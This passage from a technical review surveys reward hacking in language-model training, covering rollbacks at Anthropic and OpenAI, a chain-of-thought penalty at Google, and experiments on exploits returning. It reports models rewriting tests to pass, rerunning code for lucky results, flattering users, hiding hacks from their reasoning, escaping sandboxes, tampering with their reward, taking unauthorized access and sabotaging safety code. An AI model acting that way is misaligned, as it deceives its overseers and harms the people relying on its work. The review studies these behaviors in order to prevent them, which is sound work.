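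The effect also depended on the prompt. It measured 50.4% when tests used the same system prompt as training, but 12.9% when they used no system prompt. The team traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in that prompt. Switching off the added weights only at that word nearly eliminated the effect. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier blocked transmission by excluding from training the tokens on which the teacher and an unmodified model made different predictions.

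These conditions are only partly reassuring about self-distillation. Microsoft doesn't describe using LoRA for it, and training all the weights would make subliminal transmission less likely. Changing the prompt is less dependable protection, because the new model will usually be used with the same chat format it was trained on. Leaving out the tokens on which the two models disagree isn't practical, because after thousands of training steps, a policy disagrees with its base model wherever it has learned something useful.

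The word "artifact" in the title may also be too strong. Cloud and colleagues got consistent effects from larger models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public. Nief and colleagues could study only open models and tested harmless preferences, not reward exploits.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) give a more direct warning in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems in which one visible test was wrong, so only a solution written to fit that test could pass them all. With a system prompt encouraging such solutions, the model wrote them 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, which they checked with a language model and by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without that prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before.

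The final code in the training data was honest, but the reasoning often wasn't neutral. Half of the traces included a mention of the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. When the prompt was removed during training, the model learned to reason this way without it. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in place during training, cheating decreased.

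This doesn't seem to be purely subliminal, because the same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already cheated often, and they cheated less after the training. They still cheated more than they did after training with the prompt left in. The effect may therefore be worst for a clean checkpoint, which has little tendency to cheat and so can learn more of it from the traces.

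Microsoft's first round of self-distillation used the same mechanism for a good purpose. The policy had reasoned because its prompt included an instruction to do so. Training on its traces in the ordinary chat format, without the instruction, made reasoning the default. When a policy has learned an exploit, its tendency to look for loopholes comes from its weights instead of its prompt, but training on its traces could pass that tendency to a new model in much the same way. Microsoft also found that traces with wrong answers were about as useful as correct ones, which suggests that a new model learns a way of reasoning and not just its results.

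The evidence from Azarbal and colleagues is limited. They used only 146 training examples and one kind of coding task, and they didn't train on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. Their language-model judge also missed two or three cheating solutions that the researchers then found by hand. At a similar rate, about 2%, a judge would miss roughly 20,000 cheating solutions in a million traces.

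A filter for self-distillation should therefore check the reasoning as well as the final answer. Before resuming reinforcement learning, engineers can also give the new model tasks where the exploit is available and compare its exploit rate with the clean checkpoint's. If the new model's rate is higher, they can improve the filter and retrain from the same clean checkpoint.

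## Rollbacks at Anthropic and OpenAI

A rollback avoids the risk of copying an exploit into a new model, but it loses any skills the policy has learned since the checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back part of the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, after seeing signs of reward hacking. The main account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026.

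### Three days of training on Mythos Preview

Anthropic had noticed that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic had also noticed that the model kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

The caveats fit the usual pattern of a reward exploit. A grader that gives credit for admitting uncertainty will probably also give credit to a model that hedges everything, even when it is sure. The notes are odder, and Anthropic traces them to training environments (tasks packaged with their tools and grading) whose prompts included a reviewer. The model had carried the habit over to other tasks. Anthropic doesn't disclose what the notes contained or whether they raised scores. If a language model graded the work, a well-placed note might have raised the score, in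 which case the habit would have helped only in some environments.

This kind of spread makes the repair harder. An engineer who found a stray note and inspected only the task where it appeared would find nothing wrong there, because the model had learned the habit in a different environment.

Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared. It also changed the environments to keep the model from relearning the behavior.

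Anthropic did not disclose how it chose the checkpoint, what it changed in the environments, how much computation it lost, or whether either behavior came back. By that spring it was automatically reviewing all its environments before and during training, but it did not credit the discovery to a specific monitor or person. It also gave no rate for either behavior, so nobody outside the company can tell when the exploit began. The case is good evidence that a leading developer found a rollback practical in a major training run, but weak evidence that the rollback worked.

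Choosing which checkpoint to restore is harder than it may seem. One approach is to run the saved checkpoints on the same prompts and count how often each one shows the behavior. Saving every six hours would produce 12 checkpoints in three days of training. If the rate rose steadily, an engineer could test a checkpoint near the middle, keep halving the range, and find the onset in at most four tests.

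A small sample can make a checkpoint look clean. Suppose the policy writes stray notes in 0.1% of its answers and the monitor detects half of them. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the monitor would find nothing about 61% of the time. With 10,000, that falls below 1%. If the reward still favored the habit, training from a checkpoint with a 0.1% rate could quickly bring it back, since GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success.

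Mythos Preview still engaged in reward hacking after the rollback. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, describes the model rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement. The model's notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." This exploit was different from the two that prompted the rollback, so it is not evidence either way about those two.

### The April freeze and the summer pause

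In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and the people reviewing automated warnings were falling behind. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

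During the freeze, the company rebuilt its training software and review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so a model could presumably exploit only some of the flagged environments. Even so, the February repairs had addressed two known behaviors but left many other faults in place.

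The freeze applied to the environments. Anthropic doesn't describe it as a halt to training and reports no rollback of the runs that had trained on written reasoning.

Anthropic also tested what happens without such repairs by deliberately training a model in the same class as its Opus models on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model from before this training misbehaved less.

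That comparison supports the basic idea of a rollback, because the earlier weights lacked the worst behavior. But the researchers had added the harmful training on purpose and knew exactly where it began. They also tested the earlier model as it was and did not report training it in repaired environments, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after training resumed.

In the summer, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also paused some model work over safety concerns. A pause gives engineers time to repair environments and add monitoring, but it doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove a behavior the model has already learned.

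### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and restored the previously released version. The update had made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

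Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward takes off 0.3 for flattery, user ratings add 0.5, and the ratings carry a share w of the total weight. Flattery then changes the reward by

$$-0.3\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w = 0.8\,w - 0.3$$

which is positive once w exceeds 0.375. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 does no harm, and neither does a second change of the same size on its own. Together they raise w to 0.4, and flattery starts to pay.

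If OpenAI's assessment is right, this was a reward exploit, since agreeable answers earned approval without being better. Before the launch, a few expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good, and so did an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its deployment process. OpenAI launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

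The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test.

OpenAI acted within days of releasing the update. The Decoder (2025) reports that in the last stage, free users got the old version back before paying users did.

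| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Released the update |
| April 26–27 | Monitored early use and concluded that the behavior was unacceptable |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy quickly |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
| April 29 | Finished for free users overnight, with paying users to follow that day |

OpenAI could roll back the update before it fully understood the fault, and it did much of the diagnosis afterward. The previous version was already complete, and people had been using it. Its weights stayed fixed once it was back in service, so the faulty reward could not affect it. The rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements it contained.

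Anthropic was in a harder position than OpenAI because it went back to an unfinished model that still needed more reinforcement learning, which would expose it to the environments again. A mid-run checkpoint has also had far less testing than a released model. Anthropic therefore needed some understanding of the cause before it resumed training, while OpenAI needed it only before the next update.

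OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to make sycophancy tests part of its deployment process. Its second post-mortem appeared on May 2, only days after the rollback, so it can't show whether later training brought the behavior back. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, so it may still have been sycophantic to some degree.

### Hidden shortcuts in a Google training run

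A rollback depends on knowing when the exploit began, and a training error at Google shows how monitoring can misjudge this. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives measurements from a small run with this error.

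During that run, features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase can be combined with these shares, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

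An engineer who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the exploit was fading when it was growing. Picking a restart point by looking for checkpoints with little talk of hacking would then have favored the later, worse ones.

Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning from the penalty. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused the drop. This comparison used a separate run, not a rollback of the affected one. The affected run was not part of any production model, so Google had no released model to restore. It is unclear from the passage whether Google discarded the run's weights. Since the penalty seems to have applied from the beginning, the only checkpoint free of its influence would have been the starting model.

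The same problem can arise when engineers try to train an exploit away instead of rolling back. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may push a model toward misbehavior that is more likely to go undetected. Anthropic considered this risk when it added a monitor to its training environments in the summer, and modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

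### When a rollback is practical

To roll back a model, engineers need a clean checkpoint to return to. A large model's checkpoints take up a lot of storage. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes in a 16-bit format, and Adam's two running averages take up another 8 terabytes if each number has 32 bits. Saving both every six hours for 30 days would take 1,200 terabytes. Engineers can delete most of the older saves, but if they discover an exploit late, they may have already deleted the checkpoint they need.

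Fast detection usually saves more training than frequent checkpoints do. If an exploit begins at a random moment between checkpoints, the average loss is the detection time plus half the checkpoint interval. A run whose exploit goes unnoticed for 69 hours therefore loses about 72 hours of training with checkpoints every six hours and 81 hours with daily ones. Halving the detection time would save about 35 hours in either case.

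Detection can be slow. Anthropic did not discover that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking until late in its training, when returning to a clean checkpoint might have meant repeating much of the run. Later, its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training for longer. When Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because they treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as true.

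Even quick detection may not be enough if the damage starts before the symptoms appear, as Microsoft found with its numerical collapses. An engineer can allow for this by rolling back to a checkpoint from before the first visible exploit, but this discards more training.

The size of the run and how far it has progressed determine whether that loss is tolerable. At the scale of Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning run, three days amount to about 350,000 chip-hours. Engineers could recover some of that work through self-distillation on the honest answers recorded during those days.

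Before training resumes, engineers also need to know what caused the behavior. Anthropic linked the notes to prompts that included a reviewer and the caveats to its honesty reward, so it knew what to repair. But it found no definitive root cause for the *biased reasoning* in its cybersecurity incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task, even after searching its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series.

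The behavior appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Since it had no identifiable onset, returning to an earlier step of the same run would probably not have removed it. In Anthropic's tests, further training in added environments designed to teach better behavior reduced it.

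## Experiments on whether an exploit returns after its removal

When Anthropic went back three days in training, it also changed the environments that had taught the model its habits. A simple calculation shows why going back might not have been enough on its own. Suppose a faulty reward raises the log-odds of an exploit, log(p/(1 − p)) for an exploit rate p, by 0.046 at every step. Engineers notice the exploit when it reaches 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and return to a checkpoint with a lower rate p. If the reward stays the same, the exploit returns to 50% after

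$$n=\frac{1}{0.046}\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

steps.

| Exploit rate at the restored checkpoint | Steps until it returns to 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 150 |
| 0.01% | 200 |
| One in a million | 300 |

If the reward is unchanged, each tenfold reduction in the exploit's starting rate delays its return by only about 50 steps, and those steps repeat training that the first run had already done. For example, if the exploit reached 50% at step 400 and the engineers return to step 300, where its rate was 1%, it will reach 50% again at about step 400, so the run gets no further before the exploit returns.

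### How quickly rare exploits grow

The calculation assumes that log-odds rise at a steady pace. The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) show where that assumption fails. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had a separate training run of 100 steps, with a batch size of 128. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

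| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

A steady pace fits the two most common words, but the rarer ones took longer than it predicts because training can't reinforce a word until the model happens to use it. At a rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five batches. Going back to a checkpoint where an exploit is very rare may therefore delay its return longer than the formula suggests. But even "Tuesday" eventually became much more frequent, and Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit without preventing it.

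The lowest frequencies are uncertain because the three rarest words probably appeared only once, twice and three times in the baseline samples, given that all the published values are multiples of one in 640. Engineers checking whether a checkpoint is clean have the same difficulty estimating how often rare exploits occur. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* examines whether importance sampling could help. This technique samples from a distribution in which exploits are more common, then corrects for the difference. It is hard to do well because so many different strings can count as an exploit.

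### Scarce honest reward

A policy can also return to an exploit that it had abandoned without engineers intervening. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt did not suggest it.

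Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the answer and their own programs failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

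By the end of training, Phi used the exploit on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Both models had also become worse at solving problems without the exploit. Without access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

An engineer choosing a rollback point could mistake the middle phase for a clean one. A checkpoint from step 20 would look cleaner than one from step 5, but the exploit would be about to return in a more effective form. The engineer should therefore look at the exploit rate over the whole run before treating a low point as clean.

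Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the exploit because honest solutions earned so little reward. They tested this by replacing the hard problems with easy ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase. Llama, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still entered it. In a second test, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to the exploit sooner.

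The two-behavior example from the start explains this result. If an exploit always earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 1 with probability s, the exploit's average advantage is 1 − s. The advantage is therefore 0.85 at a success rate of 15% and 0.22 at 78%. If the log-odds rise in proportion to the advantage, an exploit that needs 100 steps to grow from 1% to 50% of attempts at the lower success rate needs about 390 at the higher one. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would change these figures, but the direction of the effect agrees with both of Wu and Tang's tests.

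Easy problems don't help against every exploit, however. In another set of Prime Intellect experiments, the model had to follow writing instructions and also received a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the model earned the visible reward only by following every instruction, which it almost never managed. It took 77 steps when the model could improve gradually at seven instructions, but only 47 when there was a single instruction that the model already followed perfectly. Here the exploit added to the reward for honest work instead of replacing it, so once the model had nothing left to gain from the task, it could increase its reward only by using the hidden word.

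### One starting model, many onsets

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how much the timing of an exploit varies. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers use it. They collected 325 runs under 33 training recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was overwriting the tests, as in Wu and Tang's work. In the other 20, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the examples given in the problem.

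Many of these runs repeat the same recipe from the same starting model with different random seeds, which resembles rolling back to the start of training with the reward unchanged. For eight recipes, Deng and colleagues took ten runs of the larger model, split them at random into two groups of five, and used the median onset of the exploit in one group to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average and by 44.5% for one recipe. If an exploit appears somewhat later after a single rollback, the delay could easily be due to chance.

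The average would be higher still without one recipe, which used a lower learning rate and had an error of exactly zero. The error was probably zero because none of the recipe's runs reached onset, and the team recorded the final step as the onset in such cases.

The time of onset depended on the training recipe as well as chance. Sampling more answers per problem made onset earlier because the policy found the exploit sooner. The exploit rate before training was a poor predictor of onset time. One policy with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach onset than another with a lower rate. The log-odds formula can't account for this difference because it assumes that every policy changes at the same pace.

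The team built a simulator to predict onset without running the full training. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At every simulated step, it samples answers and adjusts the probabilities by amounts estimated from real runs. An exploit that earns reward on one problem can become more likely on others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the team predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs.

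They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. In real training, four hand-designed orders that did well in simulation delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. Before onset, the models trained on the chosen orders were also slightly better at solving problems honestly. Onset came earlier when the easiest problems were first than it did with many other orders, possibly because the problems on which honest attempts were least often rewarded were left until the end.

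The better problem orders nearly doubled the useful training time but did not remove the cause, because the loophole stayed open throughout. Engineers could reorder the remaining problems after a rollback, but Deng and colleagues tested new orders only from the start of training.

### A cleaner start or a penalty

The experiments in *Countdown-Code* can be used to compare starting from a cleaner model with correcting one already prone to an exploit. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the problem.

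The team first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. All the answers passed the test, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat when reinforcement learning began from the ordinary model. When training began from the fine-tuned version, the exploit rate started near zero, climbed quickly, and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

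The team tried several remedies on this model:

| Remedy | Exploit rate | Problems truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Removing the cheating answers before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

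Removing the cheating answers worked best, even though the reward kept its loophole throughout about 625 steps of reinforcement learning. A policy with a clean enough start can complete a run without finding an exploit, especially if it earns plenty of reward legitimately. This is the best evidence that a rollback could sometimes work with an unchanged reward. But the outcome depends on the model. Two of eight ordinary models that had seen no cheating examples still learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

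Reducing the number of cheating examples without eliminating them had mixed results. The team fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% in every case, so using fewer examples only delayed the rise. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the two larger shares.

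Filtering requires an exact check of every answer in the fine-tuning data, but only once. The penalty requires a check of every new answer during reinforcement learning, though in this task the check only needs to detect altered files. Neither remedy was tried on a policy that already cheated most of the time, so the penalty experiments tested prevention more than removal. The tendency to cheat carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests relied on an exploit even with the strongest penalty, compared with 3% before any of this training.

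### Imperfect monitors

In another set of experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had access to the test-overwriting loophole. Without intervention, the model discovered it after 80 to 100 steps and ended up using it on about 79% of test problems. With a perfect monitor, penalizing exploits kept the rate near zero, while discarding them left it at 0.9% and slowly rising. Discarding an exploit doesn't discourage related behavior, such as correct answers that also overwrite the tests, and that behavior kept spreading.

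Penalties became less reliable when the monitor was right only 90% of the time. The average exploit rate was then 15%, because one of the three runs learned the exploit. A wrong answer that compiled earned 0.5, as did an exploit that the monitor caught, but an exploit that it missed earned 3.5. The average reward for an exploit was therefore

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

so cheating still paid more than an honest failure. If each caught exploit had instead earned −0.5, the average would have been −0.1. A penalty has to be large enough to cover the exploits that escape it, but a larger penalty also does more harm whenever the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

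Wu and Tang used a model's internal signals to detect shortcuts. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking a shortcut, and defined a "shortcut" direction as the average difference in its internal signals. During training, they reduced the reward for answers that scored unusually high in that direction. This lowered Phi's exploit rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and Llama's from 78.9% to 15.1%. A simple penalty based on another language model's judgment did almost as well, with rates of 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama. Both methods were in place from the first step, so the results show that they can slow an exploit's growth, but not whether they can reverse it once it dominates.

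### What remains after correction

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran the most direct test of whether an exploit returns, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a flawed set of tests, which the model could pass without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything. The model's success rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while its success rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

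The visible cheating subsided when the team switched the reward to the complete tests, but it returned quickly when they restored the flawed reward. Training had changed the model's behavior without erasing what it had learned about the loophole. This is a reason not to rely on corrective training alone if a similar loophole might open again.

The team measured that knowledge by showing each checkpoint the same set of solutions and asking whether they were correct, whether the tests would accept them and why. Two other language models scored the replies. The scores rose before cheating became common, and checkpoints that rarely cheated but had high scores later cheated often. Scores also stayed high while the complete tests suppressed the exploit. These scores could help engineers choose a rollback point, since a checkpoint from before they rose should have less of this knowledge.

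Blocking only some of the exploits wasn't enough either, because the model moved to those that still earned reward. Before resuming from an older checkpoint, engineers therefore need to look for exploits beyond the one they noticed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one way to do this. Its developers had an agent attack their coding environments, and it found many exploits that had never appeared in training. They kept repairing the environments until the agent could find no more successful exploits.

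Such repairs don't necessarily make the tasks harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), securing the environments reduced frontier models' exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while their task success rate stayed at about 83%. However, the benchmark tests models whose training is already complete, so it can't show whether further training would make the remaining exploits more common.

An exploit can also disappear and return for unknown reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports several long runs in which a model learned an exploit, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and it then relearned the exploit more robustly. The loophole was open throughout. Someone who tracked only the exploit rate might mistake such a collapse for a cure.

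### Misbehavior beyond the exploit

Learning an exploit can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude models at Anthropic that, after learning to cheat on coding tasks, also sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users. Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat, but the misbehavior persisted in agentic tasks, where a model acts on its own with tools.

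Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the spread of misbehavior in open models, using two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In some runs, they described the exploits in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits.

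All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, but broader misbehavior was much less consistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, the model misbehaved an average of 6.4% of the time across the tests. With the invented documents, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 12.8%, mostly because of a single test in which it misbehaved 65% of the time. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone. The replication ended with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether later safety training would have worked better than it did for Claude.

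Some misbehavior seems easy to reverse. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an affected model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misbehavior, even when the answers came from a different subject. The paper warns against generalizing this result beyond emergent misalignment.

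Part of the apparent ease of recovery may come from how researchers build the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that at first seemed to recover almost immediately after seeing a few good examples, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the effect. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and then aligned again over several cycles, and quick recovery is less reassuring if the same model can relapse just as readily.

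Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint may remove emergent misalignment with little loss of skill. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examined checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the task. An earlier checkpoint could therefore have most of the skill and little of the misbehavior. With medical training data, stopping early avoided one form of misalignment, a general tendency toward untruthful answers, in 67% of cases. A reward exploit is different because the policy often learns it instead of the task. Even so, an earlier checkpoint was more skilled in Beigi and colleagues' run, where the best result on the complete tests came near step 100, well before the exploit peaked.

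### Confining the exploit to removable weights

A third approach is to prepare for an exploit's removal before it appears. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two groups of new neurons, called *adapters*, to a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter is permanent and the other is disposable. Training then works as follows:

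1. The model writes answers with both adapters switched on.
2. If a monitor flags an answer as an exploit, the update changes only the disposable adapter, at double strength.
3. Any other answer updates both adapters.
4. The model also practices a separate task with only the permanent adapter switched on, so that it learns to work without the other.
5. After training, the engineers delete the disposable adapter.

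Flagged exploits keep their full reward during training, so the policy gains nothing by hiding them from the monitor.

The team tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the Countdown-Code environment. Their monitor recognized only tests rewritten to pass trivially.

| Training | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged exploits | About 26% |
| Two adapters, both updated on every answer, one then deleted | About 22% |
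| Gradient routing, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| Gradient routing, after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalized model stopped rewriting tests in the way the monitor could detect and instead removed the rule that it had to use each number exactly once. With gradient routing, exploits that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the detectable one. After the deletion, the model also solved more problems honestly than the starting model, by about 16 or 19 percentage points depending on which published figures one uses.

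The disposable adapter captured more than a single exploit. On LeetCode problems, the complete model used exploits 39.6% of the time, mostly by hard-coding expected answers, a method it hadn't learned in training. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%.

Gradient routing can fail if the policy cheats on every answer, because the permanent adapter then has no honest answers to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the disposable adapter and be lost when it is removed. In tests of a much smaller model on six toy tasks, performance fell almost to zero on two of them when training left out practice using only the permanent adapter. Engineers have to install the adapters before training, so the method can't remove an exploit that a policy has already learned in its ordinary weights.

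The main experiments end when the adapter is deleted. If reinforcement learning then resumed with the loophole still open, an exploit rate of 1.6% would return to 50% in about 90 steps at the pace assumed at the start. Deleting the adapter therefore has the same limitation as rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, since neither closes the loophole.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare rollback, weight resets and continued training on the same established exploit. Wolf and colleagues came closest by comparing full, partial and no resets, but they measured general over-optimization and trained a new reward model every round, so they didn't follow one known exploit. The Countdown-Code experiments compare a cleaner start against penalties, but only on a model that did not yet cheat often.

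A direct comparison would start with a policy that uses a known exploit on most problems. Researchers would repair the reward, then continue training one copy as it is, partly reset the weights of another and return a third to a checkpoint from before the exploit. Each copy would get the same amount of further computation, with several random seeds because the exploit's onset varies widely. Researchers would measure how often each copy used the exploit and how often it solved problems without it, then reopen the loophole to see how soon each copy exploited it again. Repeating the comparison with the faulty reward left in place would show how much of any improvement came from changing the weights and how much from repairing the reward.
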